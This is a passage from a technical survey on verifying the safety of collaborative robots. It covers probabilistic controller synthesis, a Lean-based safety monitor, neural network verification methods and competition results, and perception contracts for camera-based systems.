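| Always stop | 37.1 | 0 |

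Limiting the arm's force at the bench instead of stopping it raises productivity by 21% and adds little risk. Keeping the arm moving while someone is inside the cell raises productivity by another 15% but multiplies the risk by more than seven.

In a refined version of the model, Gleirscher and colleagues calculated the chance of returning from a hazardous state to a safe one without an accident. The controller raised the average from 87% to 97%, so the average chance of an accident fell from 13% to 3%. In the worst state, the chance of avoiding an accident was 63% with or without the controller. The average gives every state the same weight, however rarely the cell enters it, so the 3% is not an accident rate per shift.

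Gleirscher and colleagues had no accident data for the cell and call their probabilities best guesses. They argue that their results depend more on which activity is riskier than on exact numbers, but a small change in a guess can alter that ranking. In *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*, Stefanakos, Calinescu and colleagues (2022) applied a similar method to a robot arm on a mobile base. If a collision threatens during a movement, the robot can stop (delay 20, risk 0), take a detour (delay 15, risk 1) or slow down (delay 13, risk 2). These values are all assumptions. If the detour had a risk of 2, it would be no safer than slowing down and would take longer, so the best controllers would never use it.

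### Trying the controller in a digital twin

Gleirscher and colleagues tested their generated program in a three-dimensional digital copy of the cell. In each of 100 tests, a simulated operator reached across the bench and then walked to the welder, pausing for random lengths of time on the way. The controller detected and handled every hazard, and work resumed each time. These tests also check the translation from model to program, which the proof doesn't cover. If the tests are a random sample, the failure rate in this one scenario could still be as high as about 3%.

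To keep the model small, Gleirscher and colleagues had assumed that only one operator was present, so the bench and the welder could never both be occupied. They also tested the controller with two operators, one reaching across the bench while the other walked to the welder. The controller handled the first operator correctly but did not detect the second, and the welder kept running with a person next to it. The proof remained valid for one operator, but this controller would not have protected a visitor to the real cell.

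These tests were less closely connected to the machine than the term "digital twin" suggests. *A Modular Digital Twinning Framework for Safety Assurance of Collaborative Robotics* (Douthwaite, Lesage and colleagues, 2021), which describes the software behind the tests, explains that a digital twin is linked to a physical system so that an engineer can compare expected with actual behaviour. Without that link, it is an ordinary simulation. Gleirscher and colleagues used the software as a simulation because Covid-19 restrictions kept them out of the laboratory that housed a replica of the cell. Their tests therefore connect the program to a simulated cell, and someone still has to check that the real sensors and brakes behave like the simulated ones.

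Gleirscher and Calinescu say in *Verification of deciding requirements* that the method assumes dependable sensors, machines that promptly carry out the controller's commands, and "no outrageous or miraculous operator behaviour". They also warn that the method requires experience with probabilistic model checking, and that the model must be strongly simplified to stay small enough to check.

### A monitor that runs its own definitions

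Translating a model into a program can introduce errors. LeanSafeHRC, Rashid's monitor described earlier, avoids that step by running the same Lean 4 definitions that the proofs use.

The monitor has four settings: a warning distance, a stopping distance, a maximum speed and a maximum contact force. It first assigns a risk level of "safe", "warning" or "danger" based on the distance between the person and the robot. Other conditions can raise this level but never lower it. Excessive speed raises it to at least "warning", excessive force raises it to at least "danger", and an emergency signal always raises it to "emergency".

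Each level permits certain actions:

| Risk level | Continue | Reduce speed | Protective stop | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Warning | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Danger | no | no | yes | yes |
| Emergency | no | no | no | yes |

The monitor always picks the mildest permitted action, which is the first "yes" in the row. Rashid proved three main theorems, which hold for all settings and all sensor readings:

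- **Policy soundness:** the monitor's action is always one that the current risk level permits.
- **Safe continuation:** if the monitor lets the robot continue unrestricted, the risk level is "safe".
- **Minimal intervention:** no permitted action is milder than the one the monitor picks.

All three theorems concern the step from risk level to action. They would still hold if someone replaced the risk assessment with a function that always returned "safe". The monitor would then always let the robot continue, which the "safe" level permits. Rashid's other proofs would fail with that function, because they establish that the risk level and action are correct in seven example situations. Proving a direct link between distance and action would give more protection, for example by showing that the robot never continues when a person is closer than the stopping distance.

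The proof doesn't cover the choice of settings, and even plausible values can be wrong. The robot in the earlier example needs 1.1 metres to stop safely from a speed of 1 metre per second, so an engineer might set the maximum speed to 1 metre per second, the stopping distance to 1.1 metres and the warning distance to 1.4 metres. Suppose a fault makes the robot move at 2 metres per second while a person is 1.5 metres away. The monitor assigns a "warning" and reduces the speed, as the theorems require. But at 2 metres per second, the formula gives a protective separation distance of 2.44 metres, so the robot should already be stopping.

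The proof doesn't cover sensing either. If a camera measures the distance to a person as 3 metres when it is 1 metre, the robot continues at full speed, even though every theorem still holds.

### Checking recorded motion against the bounds

Proofs based on reachable sets often depend on physical bounds. For example, Thumm and colleagues describe an existing tool, SaRA, that assumes a maximum speed for each body part. Conformance checking tests such bounds against measurements. A model conforms to a recording if every measured position lies inside the set the model predicts for that moment.

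In the example workcell, a hand that obeys the speed limit of 1.6 metres per second is within 0.50 metres of its measured position 0.3 seconds after the measurement, as calculated earlier. A second measurement at that point can also be off by 2 centimetres, so a recorded movement of more than 0.52 metres in 0.3 seconds shows that the hand exceeded the speed limit. An engineer checks this for every body part at every moment of every recording.

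*Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) applies the idea to robots that press against objects. The researchers fitted models to measurements and tested them on four new motions, each run five times. At three speeds within the robot's normal range, every measurement lay inside the predicted sets. At a speed 25% above that range, the models did not capture the measurements well because the robot's mounting tilted, an effect that could not be seen in the data from normal speeds.

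Measurements can refute the model but never prove it, because a later one may fall outside the set. Suppose the engineer records 3,000 reaching movements and none breaks the speed limit. If these are a random sample of the worker's movements, the engineer can be 95% confident that at most about one movement in 1,000 breaks it. In a cell with 2,000 such movements a day, that still allows about two violations a day. The sample is also unlikely to be random, since people who know they are being recorded may not lunge for a dropped screw.

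If a recording refutes the model, the engineer can enlarge the set until it contains the recording, for example by raising the assumed speed limit, but the arm then has to stop more often. A model in which the hand can be anywhere conforms to every recording, but the arm could never move. The fitting method in the study of contact tasks has a similar trade-off, since tightening the predicted range of forces widens the ranges of other quantities.

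The robot can also keep checking while it works. If a hand moves faster than the limit, the software can slow the arm and switch to a larger bound. This protects the worker against later fast movements, but it may come too late for the first one.

### What would AI-written proofs save?

AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs. The engineer doesn't have to trust the AI, because a proof checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. How much work this saves depends on how much of the verification work consists of writing proofs.

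In the BERT 2 study, PRISM built and checked each model automatically in two minutes or less. It was harder to discover that the model left out dropped objects and that its sensors took too many readings, which required a simulator, a robot and ten volunteers. The search for a controller for the welding cell was also automatic, but the cell's accident probabilities remained guesses.

Theorem proving leaves more work for an AI. In the 2026 example by Yan and colleagues, a person had to find the invariant that showed a robot would never get stuck. An AI could propose invariants, and the proof checker would reject any that failed. Rashid plans to extend LeanSafeHRC to probabilistic risks and to predictions of future events, and each extension needs new proofs. Changes to a model can also invalidate old proofs. The PRISM model of BERT 2, for example, went through five versions. An AI that could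 repair proofs would help most in a project where people otherwise had to repair them by hand after each change.

A proof checker does not check whether the definitions describe the real cell. Suppose an engineer asked an AI to prove that BERT 2 hands over the object whenever the person is ready, and used the simulator's definition of "ready", which is based on what the sensors report. The AI might well find a correct proof, but the robot would still have kept hold of the object in ten of the 98 trials in which a person was ready to take it. Researchers needed trials with real people to expose the flaw in that definition, and would also need them to measure how often the sensors report that an unready person is ready.

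## What does it cost to verify a neural network?

The robots in the previous section followed explicit rules, such as releasing an object once three checks had succeeded. A neural network has no such rules for an engineer to copy into a model. It computes its output through thousands or millions of multiplications and additions, so guaranteeing anything about the network requires analyzing that arithmetic.

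A verifier for neural networks checks whether every input in a given set produces an output in another given set. For the learned policy in the example workcell, an engineer might ask whether it ever commands more than 0.25 metres per second while the worker's hand is within half a metre of the gripper. The input set contains every combination of readings with the hand that close, and the output set contains every speed up to 0.25 metres per second. The verifier proves that the policy never exceeds the limit for these inputs, finds an input for which it does, or stops without a result.

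For a camera network, the property to verify is usually robustness, which means that the network gives the same label to an image and to every image that differs from it by at most a small amount ε in each pixel. No formula defines which images show a person, and robustness does not require one, but each proof covers only the images within ε of the chosen image.

### How one unit splits the problem in two

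A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the sum *z* through an activation function. Most work on verification deals with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

relu(z) = max(0, z)

The unit leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into zero, so it is linear in either case. If the sign of every sum were known, the verifier could replace the whole network with one linear formula and settle the question quickly by linear programming, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities.

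Sometimes the input set determines the sign of a unit's sum. For example, if the sum always lies between 2 and 5, the unit is always active. If the sum can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the unit is undecided, and the verifier may have to consider the active and inactive cases separately.

The simplest way to bound a network's output is interval arithmetic, which tracks the smallest and largest value of each unit. If a network computes relu(x) + relu(−x) for x between −1 and 1, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic bounds their sum between 0 and 2. But the true maximum is 1, because x and −x cannot both be positive. Splitting the input range at x = 0 gives this exact maximum. If x is at least 0, the second unit is zero and the output is x. If x is at most 0, the first unit is zero and the output is −x. The output is at most 1 in both cases.

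Thirty undecided units can produce 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) analysed networks with 300 ReLU units each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Such a network could in theory have 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits, but many combinations are impossible, and settling one unit often settles others. They often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled all the rest.

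### What worst-case hardness means

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether the input set contains a counterexample, an input whose output breaks the requirement, is NP-complete. The problem is in the class NP because anyone given a counterexample can check it quickly by running the network. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. A method that was fast on every network would therefore also give a fast way to solve thousands of well-known problems for which nobody has found one.

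The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle asks for a way to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause has three parts, such as "a or b or not c", and at least one of them must be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can test this clause:

y = 1 − relu(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

The value of y is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true, and 0 otherwise. The network adds these values for all n clauses, so the total reaches n only if every clause holds. A verifier that can determine whether the output ever reaches n has therefore solved the puzzle.

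The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which the proof has to exclude because each variable must be either true or false. Katz and colleagues add a few units to do this, but as printed, those units allow every value from 0 to 1. A variant of the earlier example, relu(x − ½) + relu(½ − x), does work. It equals the distance between x and ½, so for inputs from 0 to 1 it is ½ only if x is 0 or 1.

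The other half of the proof also needed a repair. A counterexample is quick to check only if its numbers are short enough to write down, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) points out that guessing real numbers makes no sense without a bound on their length. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), supplies such a bound, so the theorem holds. The 2021 paper also strengthens the theorem by showing that the problem is already hard for networks with a single layer.

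The theorem implies that no verifier is likely to be fast on every network, but a particular network may still be easy to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a set of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four of the competing tools solved the whole set.

How hard a network is to verify depends heavily on how many of its units stay undecided, and the theorem does not imply that large networks are harder than small ones. The number of undecided units can vary even between networks that compute the same function. For example, the competition included networks that a program called Relusplitter had rewritten to have more undecided units, which makes them harder to verify without changing their outputs.

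### Exact solvers

An exact solver always finds the right answer if it has enough time and makes no rounding errors. Reluplex, the solver by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method for linear programming. It treats a unit's input sum and its output as separate variables, and temporarily allows the output to differ from what the unit would compute from that sum.

Suppose an engineer asks whether relu(x) + relu(−x) can reach 0.5 for some x between 0 and 1. Reluplex proceeds as follows:

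1. It sets every number to 0. The network's output is too low, so it raises the output to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two units' outputs, so it raises the first unit's output to 0.5.
3. The first unit now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which breaks the ReLU rule. Reluplex raises the unit's input to 0.5.
4. That input is x, so x becomes 0.5 and the second unit's input becomes −0.5. The second unit's output is still 0, as it should be.

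All the values are now consistent, so x = 0.5 is an answer, and Reluplex found it without splitting. It splits on a unit only after repairing that unit five times.

Other exact solvers either give each undecided unit a variable that must be 0 or 1 and pass the problem to a general-purpose optimiser, or compute the exact set of possible outputs piece by piece. All exact solvers can become very slow. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove one property of 41 collision-avoidance networks, and it timed out on four others.

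### Bound propagation

Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It passes through the network layer by layer and encloses each unit's output between simple limits. Interval arithmetic is the crudest version. The version behind many of today's best tools uses straight lines. If a unit's sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. The verifier can choose α freely and adjusts it to get the tightest result.

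Unlike intervals, linear bounds preserve information about how each unit depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, relu(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels out, which gives an upper bound of exactly 1 without a split.

Lines do not always suffice. Suppose a tiny policy turns a reading x between −1 and 1 into a speed of

relu(x) − 2·relu(x − ½)

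metres per second. The speed rises to 0.5 at x = ½ and falls again beyond it, so a limit of 0.6 is safe. But intervals give an upper bound of 1. The best that lines can do is 0.75, with α = ¼ for the second unit. A tool that relies on bounds alone must answer "unknown", even though the policy obeys the limit.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines bounds with splitting:

1. Search for a counterexample by trying promising inputs. If one turns up, stop.
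2. Compute bounds for the whole input set. If they prove the requirement, stop.
3. Otherwise, pick an undecided unit, or an input with a wide range, and split the problem in two.
4. Compute new bounds for each part. Discard the parts in which the bounds prove the requirement, and split the others again.

When no parts remain, the verifier has a proof. For the tiny policy, one split is enough. If x is at most 0, both units are zero and so is the speed. If x is at least 0, relu(x) is x, and α = ½ for the second unit gives a bound of x − (x − ½) = 0.5. Both parts satisfy the limit of 0.6.

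| Upper bound from | relu(x) + relu(−x) | relu(x) − 2·relu(x − ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 1 |
| Lines | 1 | 0.75 |
| Lines after one split | 1 | 0.5 |
| True maximum | 1 | 0.5 |

Branch and bound has an unpredictable running time because nobody can tell in advance how many splits a network will need. Better bounds reduce that number. The method suits graphics processors, which can compute bounds for many parts at once.

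The 2026 competition included a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, that searches for counterexamples and computes line bounds but never splits. It solved 1,551 of 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines the same kind of bounds with branch and bound and further refinements, solved 3,164.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that runs all tools on rented computers of equal cost. The main track in 2026 had 13 tools and 467 networks, which had between a few hundred and 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each problem had its own time limit, mostly between 20 seconds and 20 minutes.

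α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. In second place, with 92%, was Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. These percentages flatter the tools a little, because almost a third of the problems concern two very small networks that classify sentences. Without them, the winner's share is 91%.

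The table shows the winner's results on seven sets of problems.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Object recognition for indoor robots | 0.5–7.4 million | 3.5 min (average) | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Photo classification, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
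| Photo classification, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, weights mostly ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16, a large photo classifier | 138 million | 20 min (average) | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows how much the tools have improved since 2017. It includes, for all 45 networks, the property that had taken Reluplex hours per network. Three tools solved each problem in the row within 116 seconds, although they ran on much faster hardware than Reluplex did.

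In the other rows, too, size is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner verified every problem for the largest network but did not solve more than a third of the problems for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain more complicated functions than ReLU, and the designers of the transformer set had removed the problems that simple bounds could solve. The problems for VGG16 range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values slightly, and a small input set leaves few units undecided even in a huge network.

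The results for indoor robots look the most relevant to a workcell, and the winner solved 99 of 100 problems. But the input sets cover only tiny camera movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. The vibration of a running robot arm would probably move a camera further. A high share of solved problems therefore means little without knowing how large the input sets were.

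### Wrong answers

A false proof is more dangerous than a false alarm, because an engineer may rely on it. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. For most problems, however, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it to check it. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample.

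Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. They count the two together, so the totals do not show how many were false proofs. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, which its developer blames on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, α,β-CROWN had one, and Vibecheck had none.

A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the winner proved 123. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the competition results cannot confirm them. The set's designers had removed nearly all problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose faulty verifiers. On another set, where eight of 72 problems had counterexamples, ACT found one and received seven penalties.

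Two sets of problems test for such faults directly. The designer of the 3-SAT networks knows their answers in advance, and the second set contains counterexamples that are hard to find with the usual search methods. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on the second set, and NeuralSAT received eight.

### A network in a control loop

A proof that a robot stays safe must cover more than a single decision. The policy's output moves the arm, the camera measures the new position, and the policy uses that measurement for its next decision. To verify this loop, a tool computes reachable sets. At each step, it encloses all outputs that the network can produce from the current set of states, then all states to which those outputs can lead.

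Each enclosure is slightly too large, and the next step starts from it, so the excess can grow large. For example, let x be the arm's distance from its target, between −1 and 1 decimetres, and suppose the policy moves the arm by −0.5x at each step. The distance halves every time, so after ten steps the arm is within 0.001 decimetres of the target.

The policy's first output lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and a good verifier will compute these bounds exactly. But if the tool then adds every possible output to every possible position, it gets a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the arm's position. This range grows by half at each step, and after ten steps it extends 58 decimetres in each direction. This happens despite the exact bounds on the network, because the tool doesn't track which output belongs to which position.

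Tools for control loops therefore describe the output as a formula in the state, plus a small remainder to cover the formula's error. The remainders still add up from step to step. If each step adds a remainder of size e and the system halves the total carried over from the previous step, the total never exceeds 2e. If the system instead enlarges the carried-over total by 10% per step, the total after 50 steps is about 1,160e. Splitting the starting set into smaller parts shrinks the remainders but multiplies the work.

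*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition between four tools on 12 control loops. The controllers have at most a thousand units and five hidden layers. The table shows results from three of the tools on four loops. In the navigation loop, a simplified robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds.

| Control loop | Hidden units | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
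|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 5 layers of 20 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 2 layers of 64 | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 3 layers of 64 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not verified |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 layers of 256 | not verified | no result listed | not verified |

For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set one hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the original volume.

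The docking problem stayed unsolved, as in the year before. Simulations looked stable, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement, which limits the spacecraft's speed with a nonlinear formula. Frequent decisions also make verification harder. A controller that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second requirement covers 500 steps. CORA verified it only when the starting set was shrunk to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, or under 3% of its volume.

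Whether a controller passes verification can also depend on how the model treats time. Three of the tools modelled a single-pendulum controller as holding each command until its next decision, and all three verified it. The fourth, immrax, modelled the same controller as reacting continuously and found that it breaks the requirement. An engineer who verifies a control loop therefore has to model the timing of the real controller.

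### How this compares with networks on robots

The docking controller has about 68,000 parameters. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into motions, often have billions. A model with three billion is more than 40,000 times as large as the docking controller and about 20 times as large as VGG16. Tools have verified VGG16 only on single images, never in a control loop.

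Camera networks in the competition are often reduced versions of practical ones. For an object-detection test, the designers took YOLOv2, a well-known detector, and replaced its main part with a much smaller network. The reduced detector takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, while a one-megapixel camera delivers about 370 times as many pixels. The winner proved 66 of 72 robustness properties for this detector. Each property requires at least one correct detection of the object to remain after small changes to a test image. This is close to what a workcell needs, but the proofs cover only images near the ones tested.

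### Making networks easier to verify

One option is to use smaller networks where the task allows it. The collision-avoidance networks show that this can work. Engineers considered them as a replacement for a table of more than two gigabytes, and all 45 networks together need less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers as input, such as distance and speed. A policy that receives the worker's position from separate software could be similarly small, but the software that extracts the position from an image would have to be larger.

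Another approach is to train the network so that it is easy to verify. Set-based training adjusts the weights for a whole set of inputs at once instead of one input at a time, which encourages the network to treat similar inputs alike. Sasaki and colleagues include two navigation controllers with the same number of units, one trained the ordinary way and one with set-based training. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach took 135 and 22 seconds, and JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller. The benefit is large, but these figures come from a single small task.

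For images, such training lowers accuracy. The competition included networks trained to classify small photos into ten classes and resist changes to the pixels. Those designed for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range classified about 84% of photos correctly, and for 60% to 66% of photos the verifier could also prove robustness. In networks designed for changes of up to 8/255, the proven share fell to 35% and accuracy to 57%, which would be too low for a person detector in a workcell.

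Networks trained in this way can still take a long time to verify. Across six of them, four that sort photos into ten classes and two that sort photos into 200, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds per problem. A wide network had the largest share unfinished, at 14%. It was slightly more accurate than its narrower counterpart, but the verifier proved fewer of its answers.

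A third response is distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. The engineer then verifies and installs the small network. Nobody needs to verify the large one, because it never controls the robot. The closest examples in ARCH-COMP are small networks that imitate conventional controllers. One, with a single hidden layer of 500 units, steers a simple car, and three tools each verified it within 11 seconds.

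But imitation does not ensure safety. Three tools found flights in which another controller that learned by imitation failed to keep an aircraft model within given limits. The small network may also be less capable than its teacher, especially in unusual situations.

For controllers, engineers can also avoid analysing the network by placing a verified shield between the policy and the arm.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

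Mathematical proofs about networks usually assume exact real numbers, but computers round them. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A network whose output must never exceed 0.6 might therefore meet that requirement on one computer and violate it on another that adds the same numbers in a different order.

Rounding affects the verifier as well as the network. Exact arithmetic would avoid rounding errors, but Katz and colleagues note that it is usually at least ten times slower. Reluplex therefore uses rounded arithmetic and checks the accumulated error from time to time. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee correctness. PyRAT, which finished third in the 2026 competition, can account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

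Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the requirements only within a small tolerance, so one tool could receive points for proving a property and another for refuting it. Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026. A counterexample's input must lie exactly in the permitted set, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of a standard program. A counterexample that works only with a tolerance of 0.0001 earns points but cannot overturn another tool's proof. They add that the standard program also rounds, so borderline cases may still depend on the computer.

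For a robot, a margin solves most of the rounding problem. An engineer who needs a speed below 0.25 metres per second can ask the verifier to prove that it stays below 0.249, a margin far larger than the rounding error normally involved in a single decision. Someone still has to bound that error, particularly in a control loop, where errors can build up. In the earlier example of a system that enlarges differences by 10% per step, an error of 0.0001 per step would grow to about 0.12 after 50 steps.

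A margin does not protect against bugs in the verifier's code. A separate proof checker could catch these if verifiers recorded their proofs. Katz and colleagues suggested this in 2017, and Ladner and colleagues still describe it as a longer-term goal for the competition.

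## What can be guaranteed about software that learns to see and predict people?

An engineer can write down what a learned policy must do, for instance stay below 0.25 metres per second near a hand. A requirement for a camera network is much harder to write. A first attempt might be

G (image shows a person → network reports a person).

Checking that a network detects people correctly would require a formula for which images show a person. Nobody has such a formula, and if someone did, the robot cell could use it instead of the network. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, call this lack of a specification the core challenge in proving that camera-guided aircraft and drones are safe. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) still starts from the same problem.

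### What a robustness proof leaves open

Because no formula defines what a person looks like in an image, network verifiers instead prove that a network's output is robust to small changes in chosen images. For example, a verifier could prove this for 1,000 photographs of workers at the bench, allowing each pixel to change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range.

The proof would also succeed for a network that misses the worker in one of these photographs, as long as it misses the worker in all the nearby images too. A tester who knows the right labels can catch that mistake, but only for the photographs in the test. The proof covers few of the images the camera will capture in use. If a worker's dark sleeve moves sideways by one pixel in front of a white wall, the pixels along its edge change from nearly white to nearly black. This change is far larger than 2/255, so the proof doesn't cover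 the new image, even though a person would hardly notice the difference.

Robustness is also a property of the network alone, so a robustness proof does not distinguish between a worker who is three metres away and one whose hand is next to the gripper. The workcell may tolerate many errors in the first case and none in the second. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* that network verifiers cannot establish properties of the whole system.

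Researchers have therefore tried to prove less about the network. They state an assumption about its errors, prove that the rest of the system is safe if the assumption holds, and use data to support the assumption.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies, for each true situation, which outputs the perception software may produce. Let x be the true state, such as the position of a hand, and e the environment, such as the lighting. The software's output is o(x, e), and M(x) is the set of permitted outputs. Li and colleagues require two things:

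- **Conformance:** o(x, e) lies in M(x) for every state and environment in a given range.
- **Correctness:** the system stays safe even if the software returns an arbitrary value from M(x) at every step.

If both hold, the real system is safe, provided the range includes every state it can reach. A crude overestimate of those states is enough to start with, so the argument isn't circular even though the states depend on the network's errors. Correctness involves no images, so an engineer can prove it with ordinary tools for reachable sets.

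The earlier workcell calculation relied on a simple contract that limits the camera's error to 2 centimetres, which gave a radius of 0.50 metres around the hand. If errors reach 6 centimetres in poor light, a looser contract that allows for them gives a radius of 0.54 metres.

A contract that permits every output holds for any network but is useless in a proof. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), an early paper on the idea, looks for a useful contract by using what engineers already know about the system's safety when the controller has perfect perception. From this, it chooses a set of perception errors that preserves that safety.

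Li and colleagues build their contracts from data. They sample states and environments, fit a curve to the software's typical output, and choose a radius around it that contains the desired share of outputs. The true share p may be lower than the share p̂ in the sample. With n independent samples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For a gap of one percentage point and δ = 0.1%, n is about 34,500. A gap a tenth as wide requires a hundred times as many samples, about 3.5 million.

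They tried the method on a simulated aircraft that starts its approach 2.3 kilometres from touchdown. A network finds known points on the runway in each camera image, and a conventional algorithm calculates the aircraft's position from them. Whenever the contract was too loose for a proof, their software removed the lighting conditions that caused large errors and fitted a new contract. After 12 rounds, it had found conditions under which the aircraft provably stays in its approach corridor, as long as the contract holds.

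The removed conditions included nearly normal ambient light with the sun at certain angles, when glare made the runway too bright for the network. At the same angles, the sun helped when the ambient light was dim. The aircraft left the corridor in eight of ten simulated landings under removed conditions.

The proof's weak point is that it requires every output to lie within the contract, and only 92.4% of the sampled outputs did. In 30 further landings under the approved conditions, about 410 of 30,000 outputs fell outside the contract, or about 14 per landing. All 30 landings stayed in the corridor, although one left the computed reachable set. Their success is therefore an experimental result that the theorem does not guarantee.

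A few bad position estimates probably do little harm to an aircraft that soon receives better ones, but a person detector can fail in a worse way, by missing a person entirely. If the contract for the workcell allows the detector to report that nobody is there while a worker is within reach, no proof can show that the moving arm is safe, because the detector could repeat that error forever. A contract that forbids the error is violated the first time the detector misses a worker within reach.

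### Turning error rates into a model

Every real detector sometimes misses people, so another method assigns a probability to each kind of mistake. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates the plane's position and heading from a camera image, and a controller uses these estimates to steer.

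They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted its answers. The table shows the results for heading, sorted into three classes.

| True heading | Images | Network answers "straight" | "left" | "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The model leaves out the camera and the network. At each step, it draws the estimated heading at random from the row for the true heading, does the same for position, and then applies the controller's rules and a simple description of how the plane moves.

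For example, suppose the plane starts on the centre line and points straight ahead. The controller steers right at the first step with a probability of about 27%, mostly because the network misclassifies "straight" as "left". If it does, the plane points right, and the controller steers further right at the next step with a probability of 3.7%, which takes the plane past its permitted angle of 35 degrees. The chance of this sequence is about 1%.

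PRISM does such calculations for many steps at once. It analysed a 30-step version in less than 0.1 seconds because the size of the model depends on the number of possible answers, not the number of parameters in the network.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard, a set of rules that reject images on which the network is likely to be wrong. It accepted 82.1% of the images. Among these, the network mistook "right" for "left" in 4.8% of cases, compared with 10.7% without the guard, and the calculated risk for the whole system fell.

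The probabilities in the table are estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues used another tool to calculate confidence intervals, but it could handle only four steps within two hours. Their model also assigns zero probability to mistakes that never occurred in the data, such as the network classifying a left heading as "right". But with no such mistake in 2,101 images, the true rate could be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. A mistake that rare could still be the most dangerous one for a person detector.

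*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses some of this uncertainty by giving each probability in the model a range instead of a single value. It also includes a separate step that checks the model against the place where the system will operate.

### Designing a controller around the errors

Measured error rates can also help an engineer design the controller. Calinescu and colleagues do this with a method called DeepDECS. In one of their examples, a mobile robot may cross paths with another moving object. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the controller decides whether the robot goes on or waits. The robot must finish its journey without a collision at least 90% of the time.

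DeepDECS has three stages:

1. It runs several checks on each test input. One check asks whether the network is at least 80% confident, and another whether small changes to the input leave the answer unchanged. With two checks, there are four possible combinations of results, and DeepDECS measures the network's error rate for each.
2. It adds these error rates to a model of the robot that had assumed perfect perception.
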